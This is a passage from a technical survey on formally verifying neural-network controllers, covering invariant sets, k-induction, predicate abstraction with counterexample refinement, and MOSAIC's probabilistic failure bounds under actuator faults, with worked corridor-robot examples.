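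The published theorem also omits any drug already in the blood when treatment starts. It uses the starting concentration to choose the first dose, but the total it bounds includes only the doses given from then on. This makes no difference for a patient who starts with none. For other patients, the theorem would have to include the initial drug, but the same argument should still work because that drug also declines.

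The researchers did not evaluate how well the controller treats infections. A controller that gives almost no drug could satisfy the safety condition too.

### Searching from the inside and the outside

In *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025) search for invariant sets automatically. They verify properties in linear temporal logic (LTL), which can express statements such as "the pole always stays upright" and "the pendulum eventually reaches the top". Their controllers may be recurrent networks, which carry information from one step to the next, in which case the state of the closed loop includes the controller's memory.

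To prove that a property always holds, the algorithm runs two searches at once. The inner search works forwards from the initial states, like the template method. The outer search starts from the entire state space and applies the loop repeatedly until every remaining state satisfies the property.

The outer search can succeed even when the inner search never stops, as in the windy lane-keeping loop with walls at 3 m. Suppose the state space runs from −10 to 10 m. One step maps this interval to [−6, 6], and the next three steps give [−4, 4], [−3, 3] and [−2.5, 2.5]. The vehicle is therefore within 2.5 m of the centre from the fourth step on, wherever it starts. The verifier then only has to check the first three steps from the actual starting positions, and the vehicle stays within 1.875 m of the centre during those steps.

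For "eventually" properties, the algorithm searches for a lasso, a path that returns to an earlier state without reaching the goal and so could repeat forever. In the lane-keeping loop, a steady wind of 0.5 m per step holds a vehicle at 1 m, which disproves the claim that the vehicle always eventually gets within half a metre of the centre. A lasso describes only one path, so it can't prove that every path is safe. The search also needs exact sets, because two overapproximations may overlap only at states that the loop never reaches.

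Hosseini and colleagues use MILP when faster bounds are inconclusive. A violation that the MILP finds is a real violation in the model. If neither search finishes within the chosen number of steps, the method returns "unknown". Like Schilling and Zimmermann, they prove that the general problem is undecidable.

Hosseini and colleagues tested three recurrent controllers on a cart-pole, each against four limits on the pole's angle. The property also required the cart to stay within 1 unit of the centre. The searches went up to nine steps deep, with a time limit of 10,000 seconds. They report that a controller with two layers of 16 neurons satisfied all four limits, while one with a single layer of 16 violated all four.

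The published results contain two inconsistencies. In one, the single-layer controller reportedly breaks the π/30 limit after one step but the tighter π/40 limit only after two, which is impossible. Reversing the order of the four limits would resolve this, so they were probably mislabelled.

The second inconsistency is more serious. Three of the four proofs for the two-layer controller come from an outer search that stopped after one step. According to the paper, that search starts from every possible state, including those with the cart 4.8 units from the centre. No cart could get from there to within 1 unit of the centre in a single step. The software may have started from a smaller set than the paper describes. Until someone explains the inconsistency, these three proofs are not reliable evidence. The remaining cart-pole results apply to a piecewise-linear approximation of the plant,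 so they too would need an error bound to cover the original equations.

### k-induction

The set of all states outside the failure set usually fails as a candidate when the verifier checks a single step. k-induction may still succeed with it by considering several consecutive steps. It proves safety for unlimited time in two parts:

- no trajectory from the initial set fails within its first k states;
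- any k consecutive safe states lead to another safe state.

Suppose a vehicle's next position is always half its position two steps earlier, and it fails if it gets 3 m or more from the centre. The state includes both the current and the previous position. A vehicle that is now at the centre but was previously at 8 m is safe at this step, yet its next position is 4 m, so the one-step check cannot prove safety. With k = 2, the verifier considers only pairs of consecutive safe states. The previous position is then less than 3 m from the centre, so the next position is less than 1.5 m from it and the proof succeeds.

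Amir, Schapira and Katz applied k-induction to neural controllers in *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Their tool, whiRL 2.0, also finds invariants semi-automatically. They tested it on controllers for communication networks and proved properties that earlier tools could not prove.

If the second part fails, the verifier returns k safe states followed by an unsafe one. That sequence may begin in a state that the loop never reaches, so it doesn't prove the controller unsafe. The user can increase k or add an invariant that excludes the unreachable states. Each increase of one in k adds another copy of the network to the query, and no value of k works if the loop, started from an unreachable state, can stay safe for arbitrarily many steps before failing.

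### Controllers with random weights

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of fixed values. If the controller draws new weights at every step, extreme values will eventually occur. Suppose the controller in the lane-keeping loop steers by −wx, with w drawn from a normal distribution around 0.5. A negative w steers the vehicle away from the centre, so no bounded set is invariant for every possible draw.

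Lechner and colleagues restrict the weights to a range for which they can prove safety. If w must lie between 0.4 and 0.6, a vehicle within 2.5 m of the centre is at most 0.6 × 2.5 + 1 = 2.5 m away after the next step. The interval [−2.5, 2.5] is invariant for every allowed w, so a vehicle that starts inside it never reaches the walls at 3 m.

For larger loops, a second network is trained to separate the states inside the invariant set from those outside. A solver then checks that the set contains every initial state, excludes every failure state, and can't be left in one step under any controller weights in the given range. Counterexamples become new training data. If the process fails, the second network may need more training, or the range of weights may be too wide.

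The guarantee applies only to a modified controller that rejects any weights outside the proven range, not to the original. If the randomness cannot be restricted in this way, the verifier has to bound the probability of failure instead, for example with a supermartingale certificate.

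## How do finite-state abstractions verify a neural policy when nothing is random?

The reach sets and most of the invariant sets so far could lie anywhere in the state space. A verifier can also divide the state space into finitely many regions before it starts and treat each region as a single abstract state, or cell. The cells are the nodes of a graph, and the verifier proves safety by searching the graph.

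### From the closed loop to a graph

The verifier builds and searches the graph as follows:

1. It divides the state space into finitely many cells, so that every state belongs to one.
2. It draws an edge from cell Q to cell Q′ if the closed loop can move from some state in Q to some state in Q′ in one step.
3. It starts from every cell that contains an initial state, follows the edges, and marks each cell it reaches.

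If no marked cell contains a failure state, the closed loop is safe for unlimited time.

*Proof.* Let I be the union of the marked cells. It contains X₀, because the search starts from every cell that overlaps X₀. Now take any state x in a marked cell Q, and suppose the loop moves it to x′, in cell Q′. The graph then has an edge from Q to Q′, so the search marked Q′ as well, and x′ lies in I. So I is closed under one step. It also misses the failure set, so the invariance principle applies. ∎

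Extra edges do not invalidate a proof, so the verifier can draw an edge whenever it cannot rule one out, but it must never leave out a real one. Unlike the template calculation, which may run forever, the search always ends because the number of cells is finite, though it may end without a proof.

If the state space is unbounded, one extra cell must cover everything beyond the grid, and the verifier can count that cell as failure. In cruise control, the cars' positions grow without limit and would eventually leave any finite grid, so the cells must divide the gap and the speeds instead of the positions, as the template did.

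### A three-cell example

A robot moves along a 6 m corridor and fails if it reaches 4 m or beyond. Cell A covers positions from 0 up to 2 m, B from 2 up to 4 m, and C from 4 up to 6 m. At each step the controller moves the robot 1 m forward if its position is below 2.5 m, and 1 m back otherwise.

From A, the robot moves to a position between 1 and 3 m, so A has edges to itself and to B. From B, it either goes forward to less than 3.5 m or back to between 1.5 and 3 m, so B has edges to A and to itself. No edge leads from A or B to C, so a robot that starts in either cell is safe forever.

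Now suppose the controller turns back only at 3.2 m. A robot at 3.1 m would step to 4.1 m, which adds an edge from B to C. If the robot always starts between 0.5 and 0.9 m, it never lands at 3.1 m. It moves to 1.5–1.9 m, then 2.5–2.9 m, then 3.5–3.9 m, and then alternates between the last two ranges. The robot is safe, but the search still finds the path A → B → C. This path is spurious because each edge is a possible step from some state, but no single run follows both edges. The added edge is enough to make the result inconclusive.

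Cells 1 m wide don't help, because the cell from 3 to 4 m still contains both 3.1 and 3.5 m. Cells 0.5 m wide do help, because the search never reaches the cell from 3 to 3.5 m, which has an edge into the failure set. The search starts in the cell from 0.5 to 1 m, passes through the cells that begin at 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5 m, and then returns to the one that begins at 2.5 m.

### Fixed grids and collision avoidance

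Networks that advise pilots how to avoid other aircraft suit a grid because they have only a few inputs. Julian and Kochenderfer studied them with forward reachability over cells. In this kind of analysis, a network verifier finds every piece of advice the network might give within a cell, and the aircraft model determines which cells can follow. Unlike the template method, this doesn't require putting the network and the aircraft model in the same formula. The envelope proofs in the previous section deal with the same kind of advice without a grid.

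Bak and Tran searched backward from quantised collision states. The search marks every cell with a path to a collision cell in the graph, and every initial state outside the marked cells is safe. The search takes little computation if only a few cells can lead to a collision.

Quantising a state means rounding it, for example to the centre of its cell. If the controller receives only the rounded state, its output is the same throughout a cell, so the verifier can run the network once per cell instead of bounding its outputs.

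However, a proof for the rounded controller may not hold for the original one. In the corridor with 0.5 m cells, the rounded controller treats every position from 3 to 3.5 m as 3.25 m and turns the robot back. It is safe from every position below 4 m, but the original controller moves the robot from 3.1 m to 4.1 m. The proof is valid for the real robot only if the robot rounds its readings the same way.

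### Cells defined by predicates

A grid cuts every variable at regular intervals, whether or not the cuts matter for safety. Predicate abstraction divides the state space more selectively, using predicates, which are statements about the state that are either true or false, such as x ≥ y. An abstract state is the set of all states in which the same predicates from a given list are true.

*Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann, 2022) extends this technique to neural controllers, under the name policy predicate abstraction. The state variables are bounded integers, and the controller picks from a list of actions. An action may have several possible outcomes, and the verifier allows for all of them without assigning probabilities.

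To decide whether to draw an edge, the verifier consults an SMT solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetic constraints. (SMT stands for satisfiability modulo theories.) Suppose x and y range from 0 to 5, the only predicate is x ≥ y, and one action lowers x by 1. An edge from "true" to "false" exists if the solver can satisfy

x ≥ y, x′ = x − 1 and x′ < y.

The values x = y = 1 satisfy the constraints, so the edge exists without a controller. With a neural controller, the query also includes constraints for every neuron and requires this action to have the largest output. The first three constraints hold together only when x = y, so if the network always chooses another action in those states, the query has no solution and the edge disappears.

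Each query contains a single copy of the network, however long the system runs, but the general-purpose solver Z3 alone was still too slow to make the method practical. Vinzent and colleagues therefore first send Marabou a relaxed query in which the integer variables may take any real value. If the relaxed query has no solution, neither does the original. If Marabou returns a solution with x = 2.5 for an integer variable x, the verifier repeats the query twice, once with x ≤ 2 and once with x ≥ 3.

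The experiments used four kinds of planning problem. In Blocksworld, the controller rearranges stacks of blocks and must not leave too many on the table. In Transport, a truck must not cross a bridge with too heavy a load. In the 8-puzzle, a sliding-tile game, certain tile positions are forbidden. In Racetrack, a car must not hit a wall. All the networks had two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 neurons each.

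The researchers supplied the predicates by hand. Using fewer predicates made each abstract state cover a larger region, which slowed the network queries, but the number of abstract states grew exponentially with the number of predicates. An intermediate number usually worked best. In Blocksworld, the verifier proved every start state safe using predicates that ignored the cost of moving blocks. In the 8-puzzle, it proved 4,839 of 4,900 abstract start states safe. In Racetrack, it proved nothing until the predicates distinguished every concrete state, and enumerating the states directly solved that problem in under a second.

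Verifying the system with a fixed controller was sometimes easier than checking it under all possible actions, because limiting it to the network's actions removed so many edges from the graph. The networks were small, though, and larger ones could reduce or reverse this advantage.

*A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) criticised the method for requiring full access to the network, a formal model of the problem and, above all, predicates that someone must supply.

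### Refinement from counterexamples

*Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann, 2023) removed the last of these requirements with counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR). The verifier starts with no predicates, so the whole state space is one abstract state. Whenever it finds a path to failure, it checks whether the path is real. If not, it adds predicates that rule the path out and searches again.

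The corridor robot shows how this works if its positions are whole decimetres. It starts between 5 and 9, moves by 10, turns back at 32 or above, and fails at 40 or above.

The verifier first ignores the network and checks whether the actions on the path could lead to failure. Suppose the path consists of three forward moves that take the robot to 39 at most. The path is then spurious whatever the controller does. The verifier next traces the failure condition backwards. To be at 40 or above at the end, the robot would have to be at 30 or above one move earlier, 20 or above before that, and 10 or above at the start. These four thresholds become predicates.

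Four forward moves would take the robot from 5 to 45, so the next path passes this check. The verifier then runs the network along the path and finds that the network turns the robot back at 35. The abstract path exists only because the network moves the robot forward from other states in the same cell, such as 31. A predicate that compares the position with 31 separates the two cases, and tracing it backwards gives thresholds at 21, 11 and 1. The start positions now belong to the cell from 2 to 9. This cell leads to 12–19, then 22–29, then 32–39, then back to 22–29, which completes the proof.

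In the second check, the verifier tries only one concrete path for each sequence of actions. This avoids a query that contains a copy of the network for every step, but it can miss a real failure that follows the same actions from another start state. Vinzent and colleagues prove that the full procedure still reaches the correct verdict in finitely many rounds, because each round splits at least one abstract state and there are finitely many concrete states. In the worst case, every concrete state ends up in its own abstract state, so the guarantee gives no useful limit on the running time.

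The tests covered 27 trained policies from Blocksworld, the 8-puzzle and Transport, with limits of 12 hours and 4 GB of memory. The best version proved 14 of them safe and 6 unsafe, and left 7 undecided. The quickest safety proof took 9 seconds, and the slowest, which used 128 predicates, took almost 12 hours. Proof time depended heavily on the size of the network. For the four-block problem with move costs, the proof took 370 seconds with 16 neurons per layer, 604 seconds with 32 and about 7 hours with 64. The researchers put the practical limit at around 80 predicates, with some exceptions.

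They also encoded the networks for nuXmv, a general-purpose model checker. None of its algorithms proved any policy safe, but on three of the six unsafe policies, at least one algorithm found a failure faster. Edge-by-edge queries to a solver built for neural networks therefore seem to matter more for proofs than for finding failures.

Some of the "safe" verdicts may mean little because a policy could count as safe by getting stuck. If the network chose an action that the current state did not allow, the run ended. Vinzent and Hoffmann (2024), in *Neural Action Policy Safety Verification*, restricted the policy to allowed actions and also ended each run when it reached the goal. One 8-puzzle policy with 32 neurons per layer changed from safe to unsafe. Ending runs at the goal can only remove failures, so the earlier proof must have depended on the policy getting stuck. Of the six policies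 for four blocks, five were still provably safe and the sixth exceeded the time or memory limit.

*Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction* later applies the method to controllers made of decision trees, and *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) extends it to bounds on the probability of failure. The benchmarks are planning problems that do not yet closely resemble a physical plant. Vinzent and colleagues expect that the approach can in principle handle continuous states, but the completeness proof assumes finitely many states.

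### Controllers built to fit the cells

An ordinary network can choose different actions within one cell, and much of the work above goes into finding out which actions those are. Another option is to train a controller that can choose only one action in each cell.

Jin, Tian and colleagues (2022), in *Trainify*, train the network on cells rather than exact states. The network's input is the cell that contains the current state, so it returns one action for the whole cell. After training, the verifier checks the required properties on the graph of cells. If a check fails, the counterexample shows where to split the cells, and training resumes on the finer division. The cycle repeats until all the properties hold.

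The quantised collision-avoidance analysis uses the same rounding, but here the deployed controller also rounds, so the proof applies to that controller. The verifier evaluates the network once per cell and overapproximates only the plant's motion. A small sensor error affects the controller's output only if it moves the reading into another cell.

A controller that applies one constant action per cell may need many cells to perform well, because its control is coarse. *Boosting Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning via Piece-wise Linear Decision Neural Networks* (Tian, Zhi and colleagues, 2023) uses a linear formula in each cell instead. The network takes a cell as input and outputs the formula's coefficients. With two state variables, for example, it outputs b, c₁ and c₂, and the action at the exact state (x₁, x₂) is b + c₁x₁ + c₂x₂. After training, the verifier extracts one formula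 per cell and no longer needs the network.

Linear formulas reduced the number of cells needed to reach a target reward from 100 to 4 on one two-variable benchmark and from 254 to 16 on a cart-pole. For a quadrotor with 12 state variables, the number fell from 412 to 1. These counts are for performance only, and a safety proof over a graph of cells might need many more.

Tian and colleagues pass the formulas to Flow* rather than searching such a graph. Flow* is a reachability tool for plants that combine continuous motion with sudden switches. They use it to compute reach sets over a fixed horizon, so their proofs are bounded-time. The table compares their tool, LinCon, on some of the larger tanh networks with POLAR and Verisig 2.0, which verified ordinary networks of the same size. Times are in seconds on one processor core.

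| Task | State variables | Hidden layers × neurons | LinCon | POLAR | Verisig 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 2 | 3 × 100 | 2.3 | 125 | 413 |
| B2 | 2 | 3 × 100 | 0.6 | Not finished | Not finished |
| B5 | 3 | 4 × 200 | 3.3 | 157 | 1,443 |
| TORA | 4 | 4 × 100 | 1.8 | Not finished | Not finished |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 3 × 64 | 151 | Not finished | Not finished |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 × 64 | 1,054 | Not finished | Not finished |

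LinCon verified all 26 instances in the full comparison, and POLAR verified 20. Verisig 2.0 verified nine, but it does not accept ReLU networks, which made up half of the 24 smaller instances. On the four tasks with published times, training took 6% to 30% longer than for an ordinary network.

The three tools did not verify the same controllers. LinCon's times hardly depend on the size of the network because the network is no longer part of the controller when Flow* runs. With a single cell, the quadrotor's controller is one linear formula for each of its three control inputs, whatever network produced the coefficients. The result is good evidence that simple controllers can earn the same reward and are far easier to verify, but the method doesn't help an engineer who has to verify an ordinary network that someone else has already trained.

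### Growth in cells with dimension

The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables, as does the number of sub-boxes when a verifier splits a network's inputs. With the corridor's 12 intervals per variable, a plant with 12 variables has about 9 trillion cells. The number of edges grows even faster. Even if all the states reachable from a cell in one step fit in a box the size of one cell, that box can cross a cell boundary in every dimension. With n variables, it can then overlap 2ⁿ cells, or 4,096 for 12 variables.

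The grid must be finer when the loop pulls states inwards more weakly. Rounding successors outwards to whole cells causes the wrapping effect, and the loop has to contract enough to offset it. If each step rotates the state by 45 degrees and shrinks it by 10%, the marked cells can form a rough disc that is closed under one step, provided that a cell's diagonal is at most 1/9 of the disc's radius. If each step shrinks the state by only 1%, the diagonal can be at most 1/99 of the radius, so the cells must be one-eleventh as wide. That requires 121 times as many cells in two dimensions, and 1.8 million times as many in a six-variable loop of the same kind.

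If the system rotates the state without shrinking it, no grid works, however fine. Rotation preserves area, so the rotated image of a closed set of cells would have to fill that set exactly. It can't, because the cells have upright edges and the image has slanted ones.

Refinement reduces the number of abstract states when safety depends on only a few distinctions. Twenty thresholds on one variable create 21 abstract states, ten on each of two variables create 121, and one on each of 20 variables creates over a million. The number of abstract states therefore depends more on how many variables are split than on the total number of thresholds. A verifier that adds predicates only in response to spurious paths can leave irrelevant variables unsplit, as the Blocksworld proofs did with the move costs, and it builds only the part of the graph that the search reaches. If safety depends on precise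 relations among all the variables, refinement eventually has to split every one of them, and the number of abstract states again grows exponentially with the number of variables.

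## How does MOSAIC bound the probability of failure when actuators misfire?

A graph of cells can show only whether failure is possible, not how probable it is. MOSAIC (Bacci and Parker, 2020) attaches probabilities to the graph's edges. For each region of initial states, it computes an upper bound on the probability of failure within k steps.

### Modelling the faults

MOSAIC assumes that the controller is deterministic, so π(x) is a single action. It also assumes that the plant's update function f is known exactly and has no disturbance c. All the randomness comes from a fault model, which lists the sequences of actions that the actuator may carry out when the controller requests action a, with a probability q(w | a) for each sequence w. Bacci and Parker give two examples:

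- **An action that fails** with probability p. The actuator carries out nothing with probability p, and a with probability 1 − p.
- **A sticky action**, which repeats with probability p. The actuator carries out a twice with probability p, and once with probability 1 − p.

The notation f(x, w) means the state the plant reaches from x after applying the actions in the sequence w, with one update per action. An empty sequence leaves the state unchanged, which is not always realistic. If a car's failed brake command is modeled this way, the car keeps both its speed and its position for that step, although a real car would keep moving. If the controller has a "coast" action, a better fault model replaces the failed command with coasting, which the definition allows.

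A sticky action puts two plant updates into one time step, and the model checks for failure only after the second, so it misses a run that enters the failure set on the first update and leaves it on the second. This matters little if the plant cannot recover from failure, as with a pole that has tipped too far.

The fault probabilities depend only on the requested action and not on earlier faults, so the model does not cover a motor that tends to stay jammed.

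The controller, plant and fault model together form a Markov process. The probability p_k(x) of failing within k steps from state x is 1 if x is in the failure set. Otherwise p₀(x) = 0, and for k ≥ 1

p_k(x) = Σ_w q(w | π(x)) · p_{k−1}(f(x, w)).

MOSAIC can identify initial states whose failure probability is below a chosen threshold, or compute an upper bound on the failure probability over a region. Both results are conservative, so the method may miss some safe states, and the bound may be higher than the true maximum.

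### From boxes to an MDP

A region contains infinitely many initial states, so MOSAIC works with boxes:

1. It splits each box into parts in which the controller always chooses the same action.
2. For every part and every possible fault outcome, it computes a new box that contains all the resulting states.
3. It makes each part a choice in an MDP. The fault model gives the probabilities of the new boxes that follow.
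4. It repeats this for the new boxes until it reaches step k, but does not continue from any box that touches the failure set.
5. It computes the highest probability of failure that any sequence of choices can produce.
6. If the result for an initial box is above the threshold, it splits that box and repeats the calculation for the pieces.

The first step uses a variant of branch and bound. For each action, MOSAIC adds a final layer to the network whose output is negative where the network chooses that action and positive where it chooses another. With two actions, for example, the output can be the other action's score minus this one's. The verifier then bounds the output over the box with the triangle relaxation. The controller chooses the action everywhere in the box if the upper bound is below 0, and nowhere in the box if the lower bound is above 0. Otherwise, the verifier halves the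 box across its longest side and tries again.

The second step uses interval arithmetic to compute the new boxes. A sound calculation has to bound each function over the whole interval, because checking the endpoints is not always enough. For example, the cosine of an angle between −0.1 and 0.1 is 0.995 at both ends and 1 in the middle. Bacci and Parker describe the step as computing the successors of a box's corners, but the implementation uses an interval arithmetic library, which can bound functions over the whole interval.

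New boxes often overlap old ones. MOSAIC uses an R*-tree to store the boxes it has already split. This index quickly finds the ones that intersect a new box, and MOSAIC then analyses the network only on the part of the new box that no earlier box covered.

PRISM, a program for analysing probabilistic models, solves the finished MDP.

### Why the result is an upper bound

Write P_k(A) for the maximum failure probability that the MDP gives to box A with k steps left. If A touches the failure set, P_k(A) = 1. Otherwise P₀(A) = 0, and for k ≥ 1

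P_k(A) = max over parts A_j of Σ_w q(w | a_j) · P_{k−1}(f̂(A_j, w)).

Here a_j is the controller's action in part A_j, and f̂(A_j, w) is the box that interval arithmetic returns. This box contains f(x, w) for every state x in A_j.

**Claim.** If x lies in A, then p_k(x) ≤ P_k(A).

*Proof.* We use induction on k. For k = 0, p₀(x) = 1 only if x is in the failure set. In that case A touches the failure set, so P₀(A) = 1 too.

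Now suppose the claim holds for k − 1. If A touches the failure set, then P_k(A) = 1 and there is nothing to prove. Otherwise x is not a failure state, and it lies in some part A_j, where the controller chooses a_j. Each possible next state f(x, w) lies in the box f̂(A_j, w), so by the induction hypothesis

p_k(x) = Σ_w q(w | a_j) · p_{k−1}(f(x, w)) ≤ Σ_w q(w | a_j) · P_{k−1}(f̂(A_j, w)) ≤ P_k(A).

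The last inequality holds because P_k(A) is the maximum over all the parts, including A_j. ∎

The proof in Bacci and Parker's appendix uses the same induction but fixes in advance an MDP strategy that always picks the part containing the true state. Such a strategy may not exist, because a strategy in an MDP depends only on the box, and two fault outcomes can lead to different states in the same box. Taking the maximum at each step avoids this problem, so the theorem still holds.

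The proof requires every state of A to lie in at least one part, but the parts may overlap. As long as each part is a separate choice in the MDP, an overlap only adds options to the maximum and cannot lower it. Bacci writes instead that overlapping parts would make the MDP's probabilities incorrect. Disjoint parts save work, because the verifier then propagates each state only once.

### Two steps by hand

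Suppose a robot in a corridor moves 1 m forward if its position is below 2 m and 1 m back otherwise. It fails if it goes beyond 3.5 m. Every action is sticky, so with probability 0.2 the robot moves 2 m instead of 1 m. The initial box runs from 1 m to 3 m, and the horizon is two steps.

The controller's decision boundary divides the box into two parts, each with two possible outcomes. The last column gives the bound for the one remaining step.

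| Part | Distance moved | Probability | Next box | Bound for the next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 m, forward | 1 m | 0.8 | 2–3 m | 0 |
| 1–2 m, forward | 2 m | 0.2 | 3–4 m | 1 |
| 2–3 m, back | 1 m | 0.8 | 1–2 m | 0.2 |
| 2–3 m, back | 2 m | 0.2 | 0–1 m | 0 |

The box from 3 to 4 m touches the failure set, so its bound is 1. In the box from 1 to 2 m, the robot moves forward and could pass 3.5 m if that action sticks, so the bound is 0.2. The other two boxes cannot lead to failure in one step.

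The forward part therefore has a failure probability of at most 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, and the backward part at most 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.16. The MDP uses the larger bound, so the bound for the whole box is 0.2.

This bound is exact for a robot that starts at 1.8 m, where one sticky action is enough to cause a failure. It is too high for a robot that starts at 1.2 m. That robot's true probability of failing within two steps is 0, because two moves forward take it only to 3.2 m, where it turns back.

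Refinement recovers some of this precision. If the threshold is 0.18, the original box fails. Splitting it at 2 m gives bounds of 0.2 for the left half and 0.16 for the right, so the right half passes. Splitting the left half at 1.5 m gives bounds of 0 for the first piece and 0.2 for the second, so the first piece also passes. MOSAIC has then certified three quarters of the initial box.

Splitting the piece from 1.5 to 2 m further barely tightens the upper bound, because nearly every state in it has a true failure probability of 0.2. MOSAIC can't detect this because it computes no lower bounds, so a high bound may result from a dangerous controller or an imprecise abstraction. It keeps splitting until the boxes are smaller than a limit chosen by the user. Bacci and Parker list lower bounds as future work, to measure the abstraction's precision and to guide refinement.

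### Boxes that stay undecided

Splitting alone would never finish at a decision boundary, where the controller switches between actions. Two actions tie there, so the output of the added layer is exactly 0. Any box that contains a boundary point, however small the box is, therefore has a lower bound of at most 0 and an upper bound of at least 0.

Bacci writes in his thesis that the splitting stops when it reaches "a given precision". But the pseudocode has no such limit, and it returns only a list of the boxes where the controller always chooses the action and a list of those where it never does. Neither the thesis nor the published paper explains what happens to the boxes that are still undecided.

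Discarding the boxes where the verifier cannot determine the action would make the method unsound. Suppose the corridor robot fails only beyond 3.9 m, and the verifier cannot determine the action between 1.9 and 2.1 m. If it drops that strip at every step, the remaining forward part runs from 1 to 1.9 m, and a sticky action takes the robot to 3.9 m at most. None of the remaining boxes leads to failure within two steps, so the computed bound is 0. But a robot that starts at 1.95 m reaches 3.95 m with probability 0.2.

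A sound verifier must keep each undecided box and include one choice for every action the controller might take there. For the strip, the "forward" choice leads to a box from 3.9 to 4.1 m with probability 0.2, so the bound correctly becomes 0.2. The induction proof still works because every state lies in a part whose listed action is the one the controller takes. The extra choices may loosen the bound, because they include actions that the controller does not take in some parts of the strip.

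The experimental results below are sound only if the software handled these boxes in a way like this. Even if the strips are thin, they can contain the worst states, as in the corridor.

### The pendulum and cart-pole experiments

Bacci and Parker tested MOSAIC on two balancing tasks from OpenAI Gym, a collection of standard reinforcement learning problems. In the pendulum task, the controller pushes a pole left or right around a fixed pivot to keep it upright. The motor is weak, so the pole can recover only from small tilts, and an episode ends when it tilts too far to recover. The state is the pole's angle and angular velocity. In the cart-pole task, unlike in the template experiments, the cart has to stay within fixed limits.

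Each controller had three hidden layers of 64 neurons. The researchers trained them with DQN (deep Q-network), in which the network learns to predict each action's long-term reward and the controller takes the action with the highest prediction. Training lasted 6,000 episodes of up to 1,000 steps. Every action was sticky with probability 0.2, and the researchers trained their own controllers to account for these faults.

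| | Pendulum | Cart-pole |
|---|---|---|
| State variables | 2 | 4 |
| Horizon | 7 steps | 7 steps |
| MDP states at first | about 160,000 | about 75,000 |
| MDP states after 50 refinements | about 225,000 | not reported |
| Time | about 50 minutes | about 30 minutes |

For the pendulum, the initial states divided into a region with a bound of zero and a region with higher bounds. Bacci attributes the slanted line between them to the controller, which tended to push left and kept the pole tilted slightly to the right. Fifty refinement steps lowered the bounds in many places and enlarged the safe region.

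With sticky actions, every pattern of faults over seven steps has a positive probability, so a bound of zero proves that no pattern leads to failure in that time. At this fault rate, the probability of at least one sticky action in seven steps is 1 − 0.8⁷, or about 79%.

For the cart-pole, the bound was close to 0 in most of the initial region but reached 0.33 in a few boxes. Bacci concludes that the controller performs well overall but may need further refinement, depending on the threshold. The experiments do not show how close the bounds are to the true probabilities, so in the boxes that reached 0.33, the controller may fail a third of the time or hardly ever.

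If the cart-pole used the common step length of 0.02 seconds, the seven-step guarantee also covers only 0.14 seconds of balancing, or 0.28 seconds if every action sticks.

Bacci also compared the size of the MDP with the number of states in a simpler approach, which rounds the state variables to three decimal places and lists every reachable state. The comparison covers only six steps because listing the states for longer horizons took more than five hours. Even with unlimited time, the simpler approach could not replace MOSAIC's result, because it gives a failure probability for each rounded state but gives no guarantee for the states in between.

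### Why the horizon stops at seven

Longer horizons timed out, which Bacci attributes to exponential growth in the number of states. The MDP unfolds the closed loop, so each step adds a new layer of boxes, and every box produces several in the next layer. A box with two parts and two fault outcomes has four successors. If every box had four successors, there would be 4⁷ = 16,384 boxes in the seventh layer and about a million in the tenth.

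The reported sizes suggest slightly faster growth. If each calculation began with a single box, 75,000 to 160,000 states after seven steps means each box had about five successors on average. At that rate, three more steps would multiply the number of states by 125, giving the pendulum's MDP about 20 million states at a horizon of ten.

The boxes also widen at every step, as in ordinary reachability analysis, and a sticky action widens them twice because it applies the plant's formula twice. A wider box is more likely to cross a decision boundary, which splits it into more parts and so produces more successors. It is also more likely to touch the failure set, which raises the bound.

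Slanted decision boundaries increase the splitting, because axis-aligned boxes can only approximate a slanted line with a staircase. Each time the verifier halves every side of the boxes along the boundary, the number of boxes it needs there roughly doubles with two state variables and grows about eightfold with four. A finer precision limit therefore gives tighter bounds for one step but leaves more boxes to track in the next.

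Overlapping boxes cause the rest of the growth. Two different sequences of faults may lead to almost the same region, but the resulting boxes rarely coincide exactly, so the MDP stores and follows both. The R*-tree avoids repeating the network analysis where boxes overlap, but it does not merge the boxes. Bacci's later work on interval MDPs merges a box into an earlier one that contains it, which loses some precision.

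Merging is much easier when the plant has finitely many states. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* describes a method that runs the network once in each state the controller can reach, then passes the resulting model to a model checker. Different runs return to exactly the same states, so the model stops growing once it contains every reachable state. In a grid world where an agent must avoid two moving obstacles, the model had 15,625 states and took 22 minutes to build and check. The probability of a collision within 100 steps was 0.84.

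Gross and Spieker, who developed that method, argue that MOSAIC and its successors scale poorly to networks with many layers and neurons, though they tested none of these methods. Their method never has to bound the network's outputs over a region of states, so the size of the network matters much less. One of their controllers had two layers of 1,024 neurons. But the method requires discrete states and actions, so it cannot verify a pendulum that may start at any angle in an interval.

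## What do interval Markov decision processes add when the policy is random?

MOSAIC splits a box of states until the controller takes a single action throughout each part. This cannot work for a random policy, which draws its action from a probability distribution that changes from state to state. Suppose a robot in a corridor steps forward with a probability that falls steadily from 0.9 at 0 m to 0.3 at 2 m, and otherwise steps back. No two positions have the same probability, so splitting never produces a part with a single distribution. But a verifier can prove that the probability of stepping forward lies between 0.3 and 0.9 over the whole 2 m, and between 0.6 and 0.9 in the first metre.

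Bacci and Parker's 2022 method uses such intervals. Like MOSAIC, it computes an upper bound on the probability of failure within k steps.

Random policies are common in reinforcement learning. Bacci mentions that they are harder for an opponent to exploit and help when sensors cannot distinguish two situations that need different actions. An engineer could make a trained policy deterministic by always taking its most probable action, but the result is a different controller with different risks. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* gives an extreme example from a game where the player climbs a wall while avoiding falling objects. The player never collided when it always took the most probable action, but it eventually collided with probability 1 when it drew its actions at random from the policy, as it had been trained to do.

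### Intervals on the transitions

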